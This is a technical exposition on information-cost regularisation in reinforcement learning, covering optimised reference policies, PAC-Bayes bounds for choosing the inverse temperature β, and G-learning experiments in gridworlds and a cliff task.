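Neither update can lower the free energy. The KL divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, so every local maximum of the free energy is a global maximum. The updates approach this maximum as long as the starting reference gives every action some probability. If the reference starts out uniform, the first update, which is half of a round, produces exactly the softmax policy.

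The algorithm comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies the fewest bits a sender can use while keeping the receiver's average error within a given limit. In Fox and Tishby's version, the sender is the agent's sensor, the receiver is the part that acts, and the error is the cost of the action. *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization* applies the optimised reference to much larger problems and reports significant improvements over a deep Q-network, a standard value-learning algorithm, on 19 Atari games. The method also changes how the agent explores, so these gains don't show whether an optimised reference helps a planner with a small, fixed dataset.

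### A common state and a rare one

A two-state example with invented numbers shows the difference from softmax. An agent is in a common state 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time. It has two actions, one for each state. The matching action earns 1 and the other earns nothing, and the agent knows these values exactly.

At β = 1, softmax takes the matching action with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.731, in both states, so its expected reward is 0.731. The Blahut–Arimoto updates start from the same policy. Under it, the action that suits the common state has an overall probability of 0.685, which becomes its probability in the new reference. The next three rounds raise that probability to 0.814, 0.892 and 0.937, and it keeps rising towards 1. In the limit, the policy takes that action in both states, so it uses no information about the state and has an expected reward of 0.9.

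The optimised reference gives the common state's action a probability of (0.9e^β − 0.1)/(e^β − 1), capped at 1. The probability falls below 1 only when β exceeds ln 9, or about 2.20. Below that threshold, the penalty for acting differently in the rare state is larger than the added reward.

| β | Softmax reward | Softmax information | Optimised-reference reward | Optimised-reference information | Right action in rare state (softmax / optimised) |
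|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.06 bits | 0.900 | 0 bits | 73% / 0% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.19 bits | 0.900 | 0 bits | 88% / 0% |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.30 bits | 0.953 | 0.19 bits | 95% / 55% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.43 bits | 0.993 | 0.41 bits | 99% / 94% |

When β is above ln 9, the two policies have the same expected reward, e^β/(e^β + 1), but the policy with the optimised reference uses less mutual information because it makes most of its errors in the rare state. At β = 3, it takes the right action 99.7% of the time in the common state and 55% of the time in the rare one. If the reward for the right action in the rare state were 5 instead of 1, the policy would begin to treat that state differently at a β of just under 0.2 instead of ln 9.

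If the two states were equally common, the marginal would be uniform and the two policies would be identical at every β. Otherwise they can differ for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model. At β = 1 the information penalty makes the policy deterministic where softmax is random. At β = 3 it makes the choice in the rare state close to a coin toss, although the agent knows which action is better there. This randomness depends on how often the state occurs, not on how much data the model has about it, so even a million observations of the rare state would leave the policy unchanged. It could be mistaken for caution because a learned model often has the least data about rare states.

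### Frequencies forwards, values backwards

The two-state example takes the state frequencies as given. In an MDP they depend on what the agent does, so a planner has to compute them by running the policy forwards one step at a time. It computes values backwards, because an action's value depends on what follows it.

With a fixed reference, the penalty in a state depends only on the policy in that state, so the planner needs only the backward pass. Fox relies on this in his work on learning, which he restricts to fully observable problems with a KL penalty. With an optimised reference, changing the policy in one state alters how often the agent visits the others, which changes the marginal and therefore the penalty in every state.

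Partial observation creates another need for the forward pass, because the probability of each state given an observation depends on how often the agent visits that state. Fox and Tishby's algorithm repeats the following steps until nothing changes:

1. Average the current policy over observations to get the marginal.
2. Holding the policy, the marginal and the state frequencies fixed, compute the value of each state backwards, with information charges included.
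3. Step forwards through time, updating the state frequencies and then the policy, until both settle into a repeating cycle.

Fox and Tishby report that this schedule finds good solutions in practice, but they do not guarantee that each round improves on the last. A more elaborate schedule guarantees steady improvement but may still end at a local optimum, and they know of no efficient algorithm for finding the global one. As β grows, the policy becomes deterministic, and some problems of planning for deterministic memoryless agents are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case of them efficiently.

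Fox traces the local optima to the dependence between the two passes. An agent has to attend to information in order to use it, but has no reason to attend to it unless it already uses it. An invented example shows how an agent can get stuck. The agent can stay in a room and earn 0.5 per step, or walk to an annex, which earns nothing, and there take a special action that earns 2 and brings it back. Going back and forth earns 1 per step on average and uses ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of mutual information. At β = 3 this scores 1 − 0.693/3 = 0.769, compared with 0.5 for staying in the room.

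An agent that always stays put will not find this policy by small improvements. If it spent 1% of its steps in the annex, its reward would rise to 0.51, but the information penalty of 0.019 would lower its score to 0.491. The score stays below 0.5 until the agent spends about one step in eight there. While the agent rarely takes the special action, the action's marginal probability is low, so each use incurs a large penalty, which keeps the action rare. With a fixed uniform reference, the penalty would not depend on how often the agent used the action, and the backward pass alone would lead the agent to the annex.

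Claims about convergence conflict, and the choice of reference helps explain why. Tishby stated in 2010 that the trade-off between information and value has a unique global minimum, although the problem is not convex. With a fixed reference and a discount factor below 1, there is a single solution, and repeated backward passes find it. Neither is guaranteed when the reference follows the agent's own state frequencies.

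The best policy may also vary with time. Fox and Tishby describe a system with two states in which each action sets the next state and the agent is rewarded for switching states. The agent can't tell the states apart. Choosing at random earns half the possible reward. Alternating the two actions earns all of it but requires a clock, and Fox and Tishby penalize information from the clock like any other information. Suppose the agent chooses one action with probability ½ + δ on even steps and the other with the same probability on odd steps. This bias raises its reward by 2δ² and, for small δ, uses about 2δ² nats of clock information. The bias is therefore worthwhile once β exceeds 1. Fox and Tishby found that their algorithm's solution splits into two alternating phases at the same value.

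In the other example, a robot carries items from the left end of a corridor to the right. Its actions fail 20% of the time, its location sensor is right 88% of the time and its load sensor 70%. At low β it acts mostly at random. As β rises it relies on its sensors, and later also on the clock. At very high β it unloads on schedule even when the sensors indicate that it is in the wrong place or carrying nothing. The planner is given all these probabilities, so the robot's randomness depends on how heavily information use is penalized, not on doubt about the model.

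### Copies of the same action

With a fixed uniform reference, listing an action more than once changes the policy's behaviour, a weakness that an optimised reference avoids. Suppose there is one state and two actions, worth 1 and 0. At β = 1, softmax takes the good action with probability 0.731. If the list instead contains nine copies of the bad action, softmax gives each copy its own share of the probability, and the probability of the good action drops to e/(e + 9), or 0.232.

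The same would happen to the robot at β = 7 if it had one command for the left corridor and nine for the right, with the action values held fixed. It would go left with probability 0.232, as if its reference policy went right nine times in ten, even though the corridors and the data were unchanged. Near-copies of an action are common in practice, for instance when a designer divides a steering angle into many small steps.

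Copies also distort planning. In the example with values 1 and 0, adding the copies lowers the soft value of the state from 0.620 to 0.159, so a planner would be less likely to go there. Some methods reward entropy instead of penalizing divergence from a uniform reference. With n actions, the divergence is log n minus the entropy, so in a single state the two approaches give the same policy. But with an entropy reward, adding the copies would raise the value of the state from 1.31 to 2.46, and an agent would favor the state merely because it has more commands.

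Copies of an action make no difference when the reference is optimised. If an agent picks among identical actions in the same proportions in every state, its choice among them carries no information about the state, so the mutual information is the same as if there were only one such action. A designer could also correct a fixed reference by dividing one action's share among its copies, but would first have to recognise which actions are copies.

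### When there is only one state

In the example with one state, the optimised reference leads the agent to take the good action every time. The state never varies, so its mutual information with the action is zero for every policy. The free energy is then the expected value, and the best policy is greedy at any β above 0. This gives a good result here because the values are correct, but the agent would be just as decisive if they were bad estimates.

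Each round of the Blahut–Arimoto updates multiplies the odds of the action with the higher estimated value by exp(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two estimated values. For values of 1 and 0 at β = 1, the probability of the higher-valued action goes from 0.5 to 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953, and on towards 1. After k rounds, the agent has the softmax policy for an inverse temperature of kβ. A small β slows the approach to the greedy policy but doesn't change the final policy.

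The delivery robot at its single junction would therefore always go left, whether it had tried each corridor four times or 400 times. This is the original certainty-equivalent plan, which overfitted. Among ten equally good actions with noisy estimates, the optimised reference leads the planner to choose the one with the highest estimate, which restores the full overestimate of 1.54 s. In this case, Fox and Tishby's information cost does nothing to match the policy's uncertainty to the model's, whereas the softmax rule they set out to improve on at least keeps some randomness.

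A penalty on the mutual information between states and actions can still reduce overfitting when there are many states. With ten states and two actions, having to act the same way everywhere cuts the number of deterministic policies from 1,024 to two. Suppose the robot faced ten equally common junctions, all with true success rates of 0.6 on the left and 0.7 on the right, and tried each corridor four times at each junction. If it chose separately at each junction and tossed a coin to break ties, it would pick the worse corridor 39% of the time. A strong penalty would make it choose one direction for all ten junctions, based on 40 trials each way, and the chance of picking the worse one would fall to about 17%. The gain depends on the junctions being alike. If the better corridor varied between junctions, a single choice would be wrong at some of them however much data the robot had.

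Mutual information limits how closely a plan follows differences between states, some of which may be errors in the model. It does not limit errors that favour the same action in every state, and it does not depend on how many observations the estimates are based on. A designer can account for the data through β, or through a fixed reference distribution that penalises even a preference that is the same in every state. The marginal action distribution cannot simply serve as the reference in a PAC-Bayes bound, because the reference must be fixed before the data are seen and the marginal comes from a policy computed from those data.

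## How much randomness a given amount of data justifies

Fox and Tishby use a PAC-Bayes bound to argue that information costs match a policy's uncertainty to that of its model. For a single decision, the bound can be proved in four steps and gives a formula for setting β from the number of samples.

### A guarantee that covers every policy

In a one-state task that ends after one action, each action a has a true mean reward μ(a). The planner has n independent samples, each with a reward between 0 and 1 for every action, and μ̂(a) is the average of the rewards seen for a. (If each trial tests only one action, 25 samples of each of ten actions take 250 trials.) A policy π has true value V(π) = Σ π(a) μ(a) and estimated value V̂(π) = Σ π(a) μ̂(a).

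Before seeing the data, the designer chooses a reference policy ρ, an inverse temperature β and an acceptable probability of failure δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − [KL(π, ρ) + ln(1/δ)]/β − β/(8n).

Catoni proved this bound in 2003. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, gives a short proof in terms of losses. In terms of rewards it runs as follows:

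1. For a single action, the error μ̂(a) − μ(a) is an average over n bounded rewards. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on such averages, implies that exp(β(μ̂(a) − μ(a))) has an expected value of at most exp(β²/(8n)).
2. Let W be the average of these exponentials over actions, weighted by ρ(a). Because ρ does not depend on the data, the expected value of W has the same limit.
3. A positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, ln W is at most β²/(8n) + ln(1/δ).
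4. No policy's free energy can exceed (1/β) log Z. With the error in place of Q, this means that V̂(π) − V(π) − KL(π, ρ)/β is at most (1/β) ln W for every π. Combining this with step 3 gives the bound.

Only step 3 is probabilistic, and π does not appear in it. The bound therefore holds for all policies at once, including one the planner chooses after seeing the data.

The terms ln(1/δ)/β and β/(8n) are the same for every policy, so the policy with the best guarantee maximises V̂(π) − KL(π, ρ)/β. This is the information-penalised policy with μ̂ in place of Q, which is a softmax policy if the reference is uniform.

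### The square-root law

Raising β shrinks the KL term but increases β/(8n). For a given KL divergence, their total is smallest at

β = √(8n(KL + ln(1/δ))),

where the guaranteed value falls short of the estimate by √((KL + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). The best β therefore grows as the square root of the number of samples.

The divergence depends on the data, but the designer can use its largest possible value, which is ln 10 for ten actions and a uniform reference. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives the following values. The last column shows how strongly the policy favours an action whose estimate is 0.1 higher than another's.

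| Samples | β | Gap between estimate and guarantee | Odds at a difference of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 0.81 | 4 to 1 |
| 25 | 33 | 0.33 | 26 to 1 |
| 100 | 65 | 0.16 | 670 to 1 |
| 2,500 | 326 | 0.033 | about 10¹⁴ to 1 |

This removes the main defect of a fixed β, which makes the robot at the junction as random after 400 trials as after four. In this example, each trip is a single decision that earns a reward of 1 if the robot gets through. With two corridors, four trials of each and δ = 0.05, the formula gives β = 10.9, and the robot goes left with probability 0.94. After 400 trials of each with the same success rates, β is 109 and the robot goes right about once in 600 billion trips.

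The policy's randomness now shrinks as the data accumulate, but the amount of randomness does not match the model's uncertainty. After four trials, the probability that the left corridor is better is 0.74, yet the robot goes left 94% of the time. In the ten-action case, if rewards are as variable as the range from 0 to 1 allows, each estimate from 25 samples has a standard error of 0.1. If two actions' estimates differ by 0.1, with independent normal errors and no prior preference, the odds that the higher-rated action is better are about 3 to 1, but the policy is 26 times as likely to choose it as the other.

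Oddly, asking for more certainty by lowering δ makes the policy less cautious. At 25 samples, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises β from 33 to 43 and the odds from 26:1 to 73:1. This happens because ln(1/δ) is divided by β, so a larger β shrinks that term. Alquier concedes that it looks strange for β to depend on the confidence level and suggests leaving δ out of the formula. That gives β = 21 and odds of 9:1, but widens the gap only from 0.33 to 0.35. The guarantee is therefore almost the same for policies that differ considerably in randomness.

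The best β also depends on how noisy the rewards are. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable rewards possible. If the rewards instead have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the term β/(8n) shrinks by a factor of 100, and the best β at 25 samples is 326, the same as for 2,500 samples under Hoeffding's inequality.

### Why β cannot come from the same data

The proof holds β fixed while the data vary. For each β, the guarantee fails on a set of datasets whose total probability is at most δ, and this set can differ from one β to another. If the planner tried every β and kept the most favourable guarantee, that guarantee could fail on datasets from any of these sets, whose combined probability could be much greater than δ.

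Alquier solves this by listing the permitted values of β in advance and dividing δ among them, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(m/δ) for a list of m values. At 2,500 samples, a list of all whole numbers from 1 to 2,500 adds 7.8 to the numerator and widens the gap for a deterministic choice among ten actions from 0.033 to 0.051. A list of the powers of e in the same range has only eight values, so it adds 2.1 and gives a gap of 0.038.

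With only ten actions, a list is of little use because the divergence cannot vary much. The divergence can vary far more when there are many states. With 100 states and four actions, for example, the β that suits a deterministic policy is almost seven times the β that suits a policy equal to the reference.

Alquier also warns against trusting a β chosen this way. If the bound is loose, the β that minimises it will probably perform poorly in practice. This matters for a softmax planner because β is part of its policy. For a greedy planner, β appears only in the analysis, so a bad value weakens only the guarantee.

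### A greedy planner's guarantee

A policy that always takes the same one of ten actions has a divergence of ln 10 from the uniform reference. The gaps in the table therefore also apply to the greedy policy, which always chooses the action with the best record. As Alquier observes, this policy satisfies the same bound as the softmax distribution, although the softmax bound can be tighter when several actions have similar records.

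The advantage can be small, as in the robot example. After four trials of each corridor, the bound guarantees that always going left succeeds at least 7.1% of the time, and the softmax policy raises that figure to 7.7%. Both are far below the true success rate of about 60%.

Softmax does worse in expected reward. If the robot initially treats all success rates as equally likely, then after its trials it should expect to get through 66.7% of the time on the left and 50% on the right. Always going left is therefore better than the softmax policy, which has an expected success rate of 65.6%. Choosing randomly raises the guaranteed success rate by 0.6 percentage points but lowers the expected rate by 1.0 points. The guarantee comes from a bound on how far a policy's estimate can exceed its true value, and a designer who cares about expected reward has no reason to maximise it.

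### What changes with many states

Now suppose there are |S| states and each sample reveals the reward of every action in every state. The policy's value is its average reward over the states, whose frequencies are known. Let the reference be uniform over all |A|^|S| deterministic policies. Each deterministic policy then has a divergence of |S| ln |A| from the reference, which gives a gap of √((|S| ln |A| + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

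This is the square root from the policy-counting bound, apart from a factor inside the logarithm that accounts for errors in the transitions. At 2,500 samples and δ = 0.05, the gap is 0.045 for ten states with two actions and 0.17 for 100 states with four actions. A random policy that stays close to the reference in most states has a smaller divergence, and so a smaller gap.

The divergence is an unweighted sum over states, whereas the policy's value weights states by how often they occur. The policy with the best guarantee therefore uses an inverse temperature of βp(s) in a state with frequency p(s). With ten equally common states, two actions and 25 samples, β is 45, so the inverse temperature in each state is 4.5. For a single state with two actions, it would be 27. If the errors in different states are independent, a sharper version of the bound raises 4.5 to 14. INFO-RL weights its penalty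 by how often the agent visits each state, so it uses the same β everywhere, and its policy differs from the one with the best guarantee.

If N states are equally common and share a single reference ρ, the divergences sum to N[I(S; A) + KL(π̄, ρ)], where π̄ is the policy's marginal. The mutual information between states and actions can therefore appear in a valid bound, multiplied by the number of states. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2011) credits Tishby and Polani with suggesting this mutual information as a natural regulariser.

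*PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Contextual Bandits* (Seldin, Auer and colleagues, 2011) derives such a bound for contextual bandits, in which an agent sees a state, takes one action and learns only that action's reward. The bound on the reward lost in each round scales as √(N I(S; A)), where N is the number of states and I(S; A) is the mutual information between states and actions. If the policy uses all the information it has about the state, the bound scales as √(N ln K), where K is the number of actions. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) describes the same result in terms of a distribution over all K^N deterministic policies.

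The remaining term, KL(π̄, ρ), vanishes only if the reference equals the marginal, which depends on the data. The designer can get close to the marginal by listing possible references in advance, just as with β. Suppose a robot faces 100 equally common junctions, each with two corridors, and its plan goes left at 90 of them. Under a uniform reference, the divergence is 100 ln 2, or 69.3 nats. A reference that goes left 90% of the time lowers it to 32.5 nats, which is exactly 100 times the mutual information. If the designer lists 101 references, one for each whole percentage from 0% to 100% left, the list adds ln 101, or 4.6 nats. The total is then 37.1 nats, just over half the figure for the uniform reference.

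This saving disappears when there is only one state. With the optimised reference, always going left added nothing to the bound. But "always left" and "always right" must both be on the list of possible references before the data arrive, and choosing from a list of two adds ln 2 to the bound, equal to the divergence of a deterministic policy from an even split.

Other references meet the condition without a list. *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (2022) uses the logging policy, the policy that collected the data. The designer knows this policy before seeing any rewards. Because it represents current practice, the penalty discourages departures from it unless the data support them.

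### From one decision to a sequence

Rubin, Shamir and Tishby extended the argument to MDPs. In the abstract of their 2012 chapter, they claim that information-penalised policies are robust to uncertainty when the agent only partly knows the parameters of its MDP. The result Tishby announced in 2010 was narrower and covered only the rewards. In the abstract of his December 2011 talk, he again mentions only rewards, and adds that one term is both the information the agent gains and a penalty on the complexity of what it learns.

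Rewards are much easier to handle than transitions, as the following unpublished derivation shows. Suppose the agent knows the transition probabilities exactly, each run has a fixed number of steps, the total reward lies between 0 and 1, and each of n samples reveals a reward for every state-action pair. We can then replace the action in the one-step proof with a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in a run. The proof then requires the KL divergence between the trajectory distributions under π and under the reference.

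A trajectory's probability is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the log ratio. The expected log ratio is therefore the expected sum of log(π(a | s)/ρ(a | s)) along the trajectory, which is INFO-RL's control information. The one-step bound thus holds with control information in place of the KL divergence, and for a fixed reference policy ρ, INFO-RL's policy has the best guarantee.

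Using control information instead of counting policies can make the gap much smaller. In a ten-step run through a maze of 100 junctions with two exits each, a deterministic policy uses at most 10 ln 2, or 6.9 nats, of control information, because only the junctions on its route contribute. At 25 samples, this gives a gap of 0.45. Under a uniform reference over all deterministic policies, the divergence is 69.3 nats and the gap is 1.2, which is too large to constrain a value between 0 and 1.

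This argument no longer works if the agent has to estimate the transitions. The learned model gives trajectories the wrong probabilities, and an error in one transition changes the estimated value of every policy that might pass through it. A designer can go back to bounding the error of each deterministic policy as a whole. But the divergence then includes choices in states that the policy almost never visits, and the policy-counting bound has a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² for errors that build up over time. The robot faces this harder case, because whether a corridor is clear determines the robot's next state as well as its reward.

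A guarantee over whole policies also describes a slightly different kind of randomness, in which the agent draws one deterministic policy at the start and keeps to it. An agent that chooses at random on every visit behaves differently if it returns to the same state. For the robot in the real building, an even split is worth 0.787 if the robot picks one corridor for good and 0.788 if it picks again before every trip. The difference is tiny here, but a bound for one kind of randomness does not automatically hold for the other.

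### Information about the data

A more basic objection is that a policy overfits because it depends on its dataset, and information about states measures that dependence indirectly at best. Steps 1 and 2 of the proof imply that, averaged over datasets, V̂(π) exceeds V(π) by at most the average of KL(π, ρ)/β, plus β/(8n). The reference ρ that makes this bound tightest is the policy's average over all the datasets that the environment might have produced. This ρ is allowed because it does not depend on the dataset the planner received, but computing it requires knowing the true environment.

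With this reference, the average divergence equals the mutual information between the dataset D and the action, and the best β gives

average overestimate ≤ √(I(D; A)/(2n)).

Alquier traces mutual-information bounds of this kind to a technique that Catoni developed in the early 2000s and that others later rediscovered.

For the greedy planner with ten equally good actions, the limit is close to the actual overestimate. The planner's choice carries at most ln 10 nats of information about the data, so at 25 samples it overestimates the value of its chosen action by at most 0.21 on average. If the rewards are fair coin tosses, the average overestimate is about 0.15, even though the mutual information between state and action is zero.

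A policy can also use more information about the state than about the data. Suppose a designer who has seen no data writes a policy that goes left at odd-numbered junctions and right at even-numbered ones. It uses ln 2 nats of information about the state and none about the data, so it cannot overfit. A penalty on state information would still discourage it.

The dataset information can be no larger than the average divergence from any reference that ignores the data. With a fixed reference ρ and N equally common states, N[I(S; A) + KL(π̄, ρ)] is therefore, on average, at least the dataset information, so the information penalty limits overfitting. Fox and Tishby's optimised reference removes the KL(π̄, ρ) term, and the penalty then no longer provides this limit.

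*Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback* (2024) contrasts the state information in Seldin and colleagues' bound with the information between the environment and its best action, which other bounds use. State information measures how complex a rule is, while the information used in the other bounds measures how much an agent still has to learn about its environment.

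*Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (Ortega, 2026) applies the free energy directly to the training sample. It uses the same notation, I(S; A), as Fox and Tishby, but here S is the sample and A is what the learner produces from it. Ortega calls the difference between true and measured loss the sample distortion. For any output fixed in advance, the distortion averages zero over samples. True loss exceeds measured loss on average only when the learner gives more weight to outputs whose measured loss happens to be below their true loss.

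The amount of dependence on the sample does not determine whether a distortion raises or lowers the average loss. In Ortega's example with two samples and two outputs, the learner picks the matching output with probability q. One pattern of distortion raises the average loss by c(2q − 1), while the same pattern with its signs reversed lowers it by the same amount. The dependence on the sample is identical in both cases. He concludes that less dependence need not improve generalisation, since a stronger penalty can also remove useful dependence.

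Two other results in the paper weaken the case for one correct level of randomness. Ortega replaces the KL divergence with Pearson's χ² and then with the squared Hellinger distance, and each produces a different random policy on the same task with about the same mutual information. He also holds that no value of β is privileged, because each corresponds to a different attitude to risk. His learning objective divides the information penalty by βn, so a constant β in his notation makes the weight on value grow in proportion to n. In Catoni's bound, growth that fast would stop the last term from shrinking. The square-root law is thus a property of one worst-case bound, and Alquier also covers conditions on the losses that allow faster rates.

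### Regularised policies on new tasks

Researchers have studied whether penalised policies generalise, but usually for a different kind of data. *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (2021) considers an agent that trains on a sample of tasks and then faces a new one from the same distribution. The agent can practise on the training tasks without limit, so its uncertainty is about which tasks exist and how common they are.

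Without further assumptions, the number of training tasks needed can grow exponentially with the length of a task. In the proof, each task has a binary code, which the agent's path reveals one digit at a time with high probability. Only the last action affects how well the agent does. With 20 digits there are about a million tasks, so an agent trained on a much smaller sample will encounter codes it has never seen, and for those it has no basis for choosing the last action.

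The paper then adds a penalty on the policy and shows that this makes the trained policy stable, so that removing one training task changes it only slightly. Stability limits the gap between performance on training tasks and on new ones. The resulting guarantee is tighter than one based on the number of policies when the tasks share enough structure, for instance when no history is vastly more likely in one task than in another. In this setting the penalty makes training more reliable, but the theory does not imply that random behaviour is best in the end. The best policy for the whole distribution of tasks can still be deterministic if it can use the full history.

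*Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) limits a different kind of information. Its agent compresses observations into an internal representation, and the designer sets how many bits per run it may use. The agent also learns to predict its next representation from the current one and its action. Correctly predicted observations use few bits, so the agent can save bits by choosing predictable situations. A car controlled this way would leave a larger gap to the vehicle in front rather than overtake, because overtaking requires constant attention.

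Eysenbach and colleagues report up to five times the reward of a standard compression method at the same number of bits, as well as greater robustness and better performance on new tasks. These results support the view that an agent which uses less information is less sensitive to irrelevant detail. But the method also makes the agent avoid states where its model predicts poorly. This may explain much of the robustness, and the measure of a reactive agent's information use does not include it. The designer also sets the limit on bits, which does not depend on how much data the agent has.

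PAC-Bayes methods address the amount of data more directly. Fard and Pineau, in *PAC-Bayesian Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), gave the first such bounds for learning from a fixed batch of experience in problems with finitely many states. The bounds hold even if the reference, called the prior in PAC-Bayes, is wrong. In their experiments, the method used informative priors and, unlike standard Bayesian methods, ignored misleading ones.

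*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the basic inequality assumes bounded losses and independent samples, and that typical reinforcement learning, with its sequential data, violates both assumptions. According to the survey, the approach is most useful when the set of policies is large but the good ones lie close together. If only one isolated policy is good, the divergence is as large as the logarithm of the number of policies, and the bound is no tighter than one based on counting them.

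*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) develops a bound that accounts for dependence between successive observations. It reports that the certificates for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm that trains random policies, are tight enough to be informative. A new version of the algorithm optimises the bound during training and remained competitive with existing methods on several simulated control tasks.

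The divergence in that bound compares distributions over a policy's parameters and does not measure how random its actions are. An agent could draw its network's parameters at random and then act deterministically, or keep the parameters fixed and choose every action at random. A small divergence limits how far training can tailor the network to its data, but it does not determine how random the agent should be in a given state.

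*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still subtracts the information between states and actions from reward, but for another purpose, which is to model agents with limited internal resources. The weight on the penalty represents how demanding a complex policy is for the agent, and the objective contains no term for the number of observations. That is reasonable for an agent whose capacity really is limited, because more data does not make a complex policy easier to carry out.

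## Setting the temperature as learning proceeds

A learner that gathers data one step at a time constantly revises its estimates, so a β that suits it at the start will soon be too low. The square-root law is one schedule for raising β. Most of the schedules that researchers have tried came from work on a different problem, the bias that arises when an agent takes the maximum of noisy values.

### G-learning

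*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, by Fox, Pakman and Tishby, introduced G-learning, which applies the soft Bellman equation to experience one step at a time. The agent has no model of its environment. It keeps a table G(s, a) of action values, net of the information charges it expects to pay later. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it makes the update

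G(s, a) ← (1 − α) G(s, a) + α [r + (γ/β) log Σ ρ(a′ | s′) exp(βG(s′, a′))].

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new target in brackets. (The paper minimises costs, so its signs are reversed.) The reference policy ρ is fixed, and it is uniform in the experiments. It could also encode rough knowledge, such as that walking into a wall is usually a bad idea.

As β approaches infinity, the method becomes Q-learning, whose target uses the highest action value in the next state. For any fixed β, the table converges to the solution for that β if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. To reach the optimal policy, the agent therefore has to raise β towards infinity as it learns.

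Suppose two actions are truly worth 1 and 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The expected average of the two estimates is 0.5, and the expected value of the higher one is 1.20. As β rises, the expected soft value moves continuously from 0.5 to 1.20, so at some β it equals 1, the true value of the better action.

The same argument works for any state in which the current estimates are unbiased. It proves that a suitable β exists but does not give its value, which can differ between states and between updates. In the earlier example of ten equally good actions, the right β is 0. *Taming the Noise* describes a hypothetical oracle that the agent could consult before each update.

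### Gridworlds and a cliff

Without an oracle, Fox, Pakman and Tishby used the linear schedule β = kt, where t is the number of updates so far. Their main test was a grid of 8 × 8 squares, some of them walls, with a goal that ended the episode. The agent could move in any of eight directions or stay put, and 80% of the time it then slid at random towards a neighbouring square. They tried three kinds of cost:

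- a fixed cost of 1 per step;
- a random cost with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2;
- a random cost with a standard deviation of 4, whose mean they drew separately for each state and action from between 1 and 3.

The experiments compared G-learning with other algorithms, including Q-learning, Double Q-learning (which keeps two sets of estimates to reduce bias) and Ψ-learning, a related soft method with no adjustable β. Each algorithm ran for 250,000 iterations, and the results are averages over 100 runs. At every iteration the experimenters picked a state and an action uniformly at random, so all the algorithms learned from the same kind of data.

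In both settings with random costs, G-learning had less bias, a lower average error in its values and a better policy than every method it was compared with. The paper calls these results statistically significant but shows no confidence intervals. It does not claim the same advantage in the fixed-cost setting.

The comparison also included a method that always updates towards the reference policy, as if β stayed at 0. At first this method did better than Q-learning in every gridworld, because Q-learning's early updates relied on very few samples and had to be undone by later ones. It then fell behind because it was learning the values of a random policy. G-learning also had the early advantage over Q-learning, but it did not fall behind later.

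These results concern randomness in the updates. The data came from uniform sampling, and the experimenters judged each algorithm by the greedy policy for its current estimates. They never tested whether the agent should act at random once it had learned.

A second task did measure performance during learning. The agent had to walk from one corner of a grid to another along the edge of a cliff, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 5 for a fall. Moves always worked as intended, but the agent made a random move 10% of the time. Q-learning quickly found the short route along the edge and kept falling off the cliff. Expected SARSA, an algorithm that takes its own random moves into account, learned to stay away from the edge, and G-learning stayed away even more reliably. An agent near the edge has to rule out downward moves, which incurs a large information penalty, while an agent farther away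 can move almost at random without much harm.

### What the linear schedule follows

A schedule that depends only on t sets the same temperature in every state, however much data each state has. This hardly mattered in the gridworlds, because uniform sampling updated every state-action pair at the same rate, at least 430 times each by the end. The number of iterations was therefore a fair measure of the amount of data behind each estimate. An agent that chooses its own path may visit one state thousands of times before it first sees another. On a linear schedule, it would then treat its first estimates in the new state as though they were well tested.

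Fox, Pakman and Tishby chose k for each task from five preliminary runs with different values, keeping the one with the lowest cost. Q-learning had no such parameter to tune. The chosen values, and the final β they imply after 250,000 iterations, were:

| Task | k | Final β |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, fixed cost | 0.001 | 250 |
| Gridworld, standard deviation 2 | 0.0001 | 25 |
| Gridworld, standard deviation 4 | 0.00005 | 12.5 |
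| Cliff | 0.000001 | 0.25 |

In the gridworlds, k fell as the costs became noisier, as it should if β follows uncertainty. The cliff does not fit this pattern. Its costs and moves were deterministic, so one visit was enough to learn what an action did, yet it had by far the slowest schedule. At a β of 0.25, a difference of 5 in estimated cost, which is the cost of a fall, changes the odds between two actions only by a factor of 3.5. The low β kept the agent away from the edge while it explored, which is useful but has little to do with uncertainty about the environment.

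The paper also tested making β inversely proportional to a running average of the Bellman error, the difference between an update's target and the old entry, and got results similar to those of the linear schedule. This average reflects the progress of learning, but it combines all states and is an imperfect measure of what remains to be learned. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel if the errors are signed, while randomness in the rewards keeps an average of unsigned errors above zero however much data the agent has.

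### A formula for two actions

Fox (2019), in *Toward Provably Unbiased Temporal-Difference Value Estimation*, supplied a value for the missing β in the case of two actions. Let A be the estimated advantage of the truly better action over the other, and suppose that A has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then the right inverse temperature is

β = 2μ/σ².

Fox's target is the average of the two estimates under the softmax policy, without the information penalty that G-learning subtracts. This average falls short of the better action's estimate by A/(1 + exp(βA)). The expected shortfall is the integral of this quantity times the normal density of A. At the prescribed β, the factor exp(μA/σ²) in the density cancels the factor exp(−βA/2) in the softmax weight. The remaining expression is an odd function of A, so it integrates to zero.

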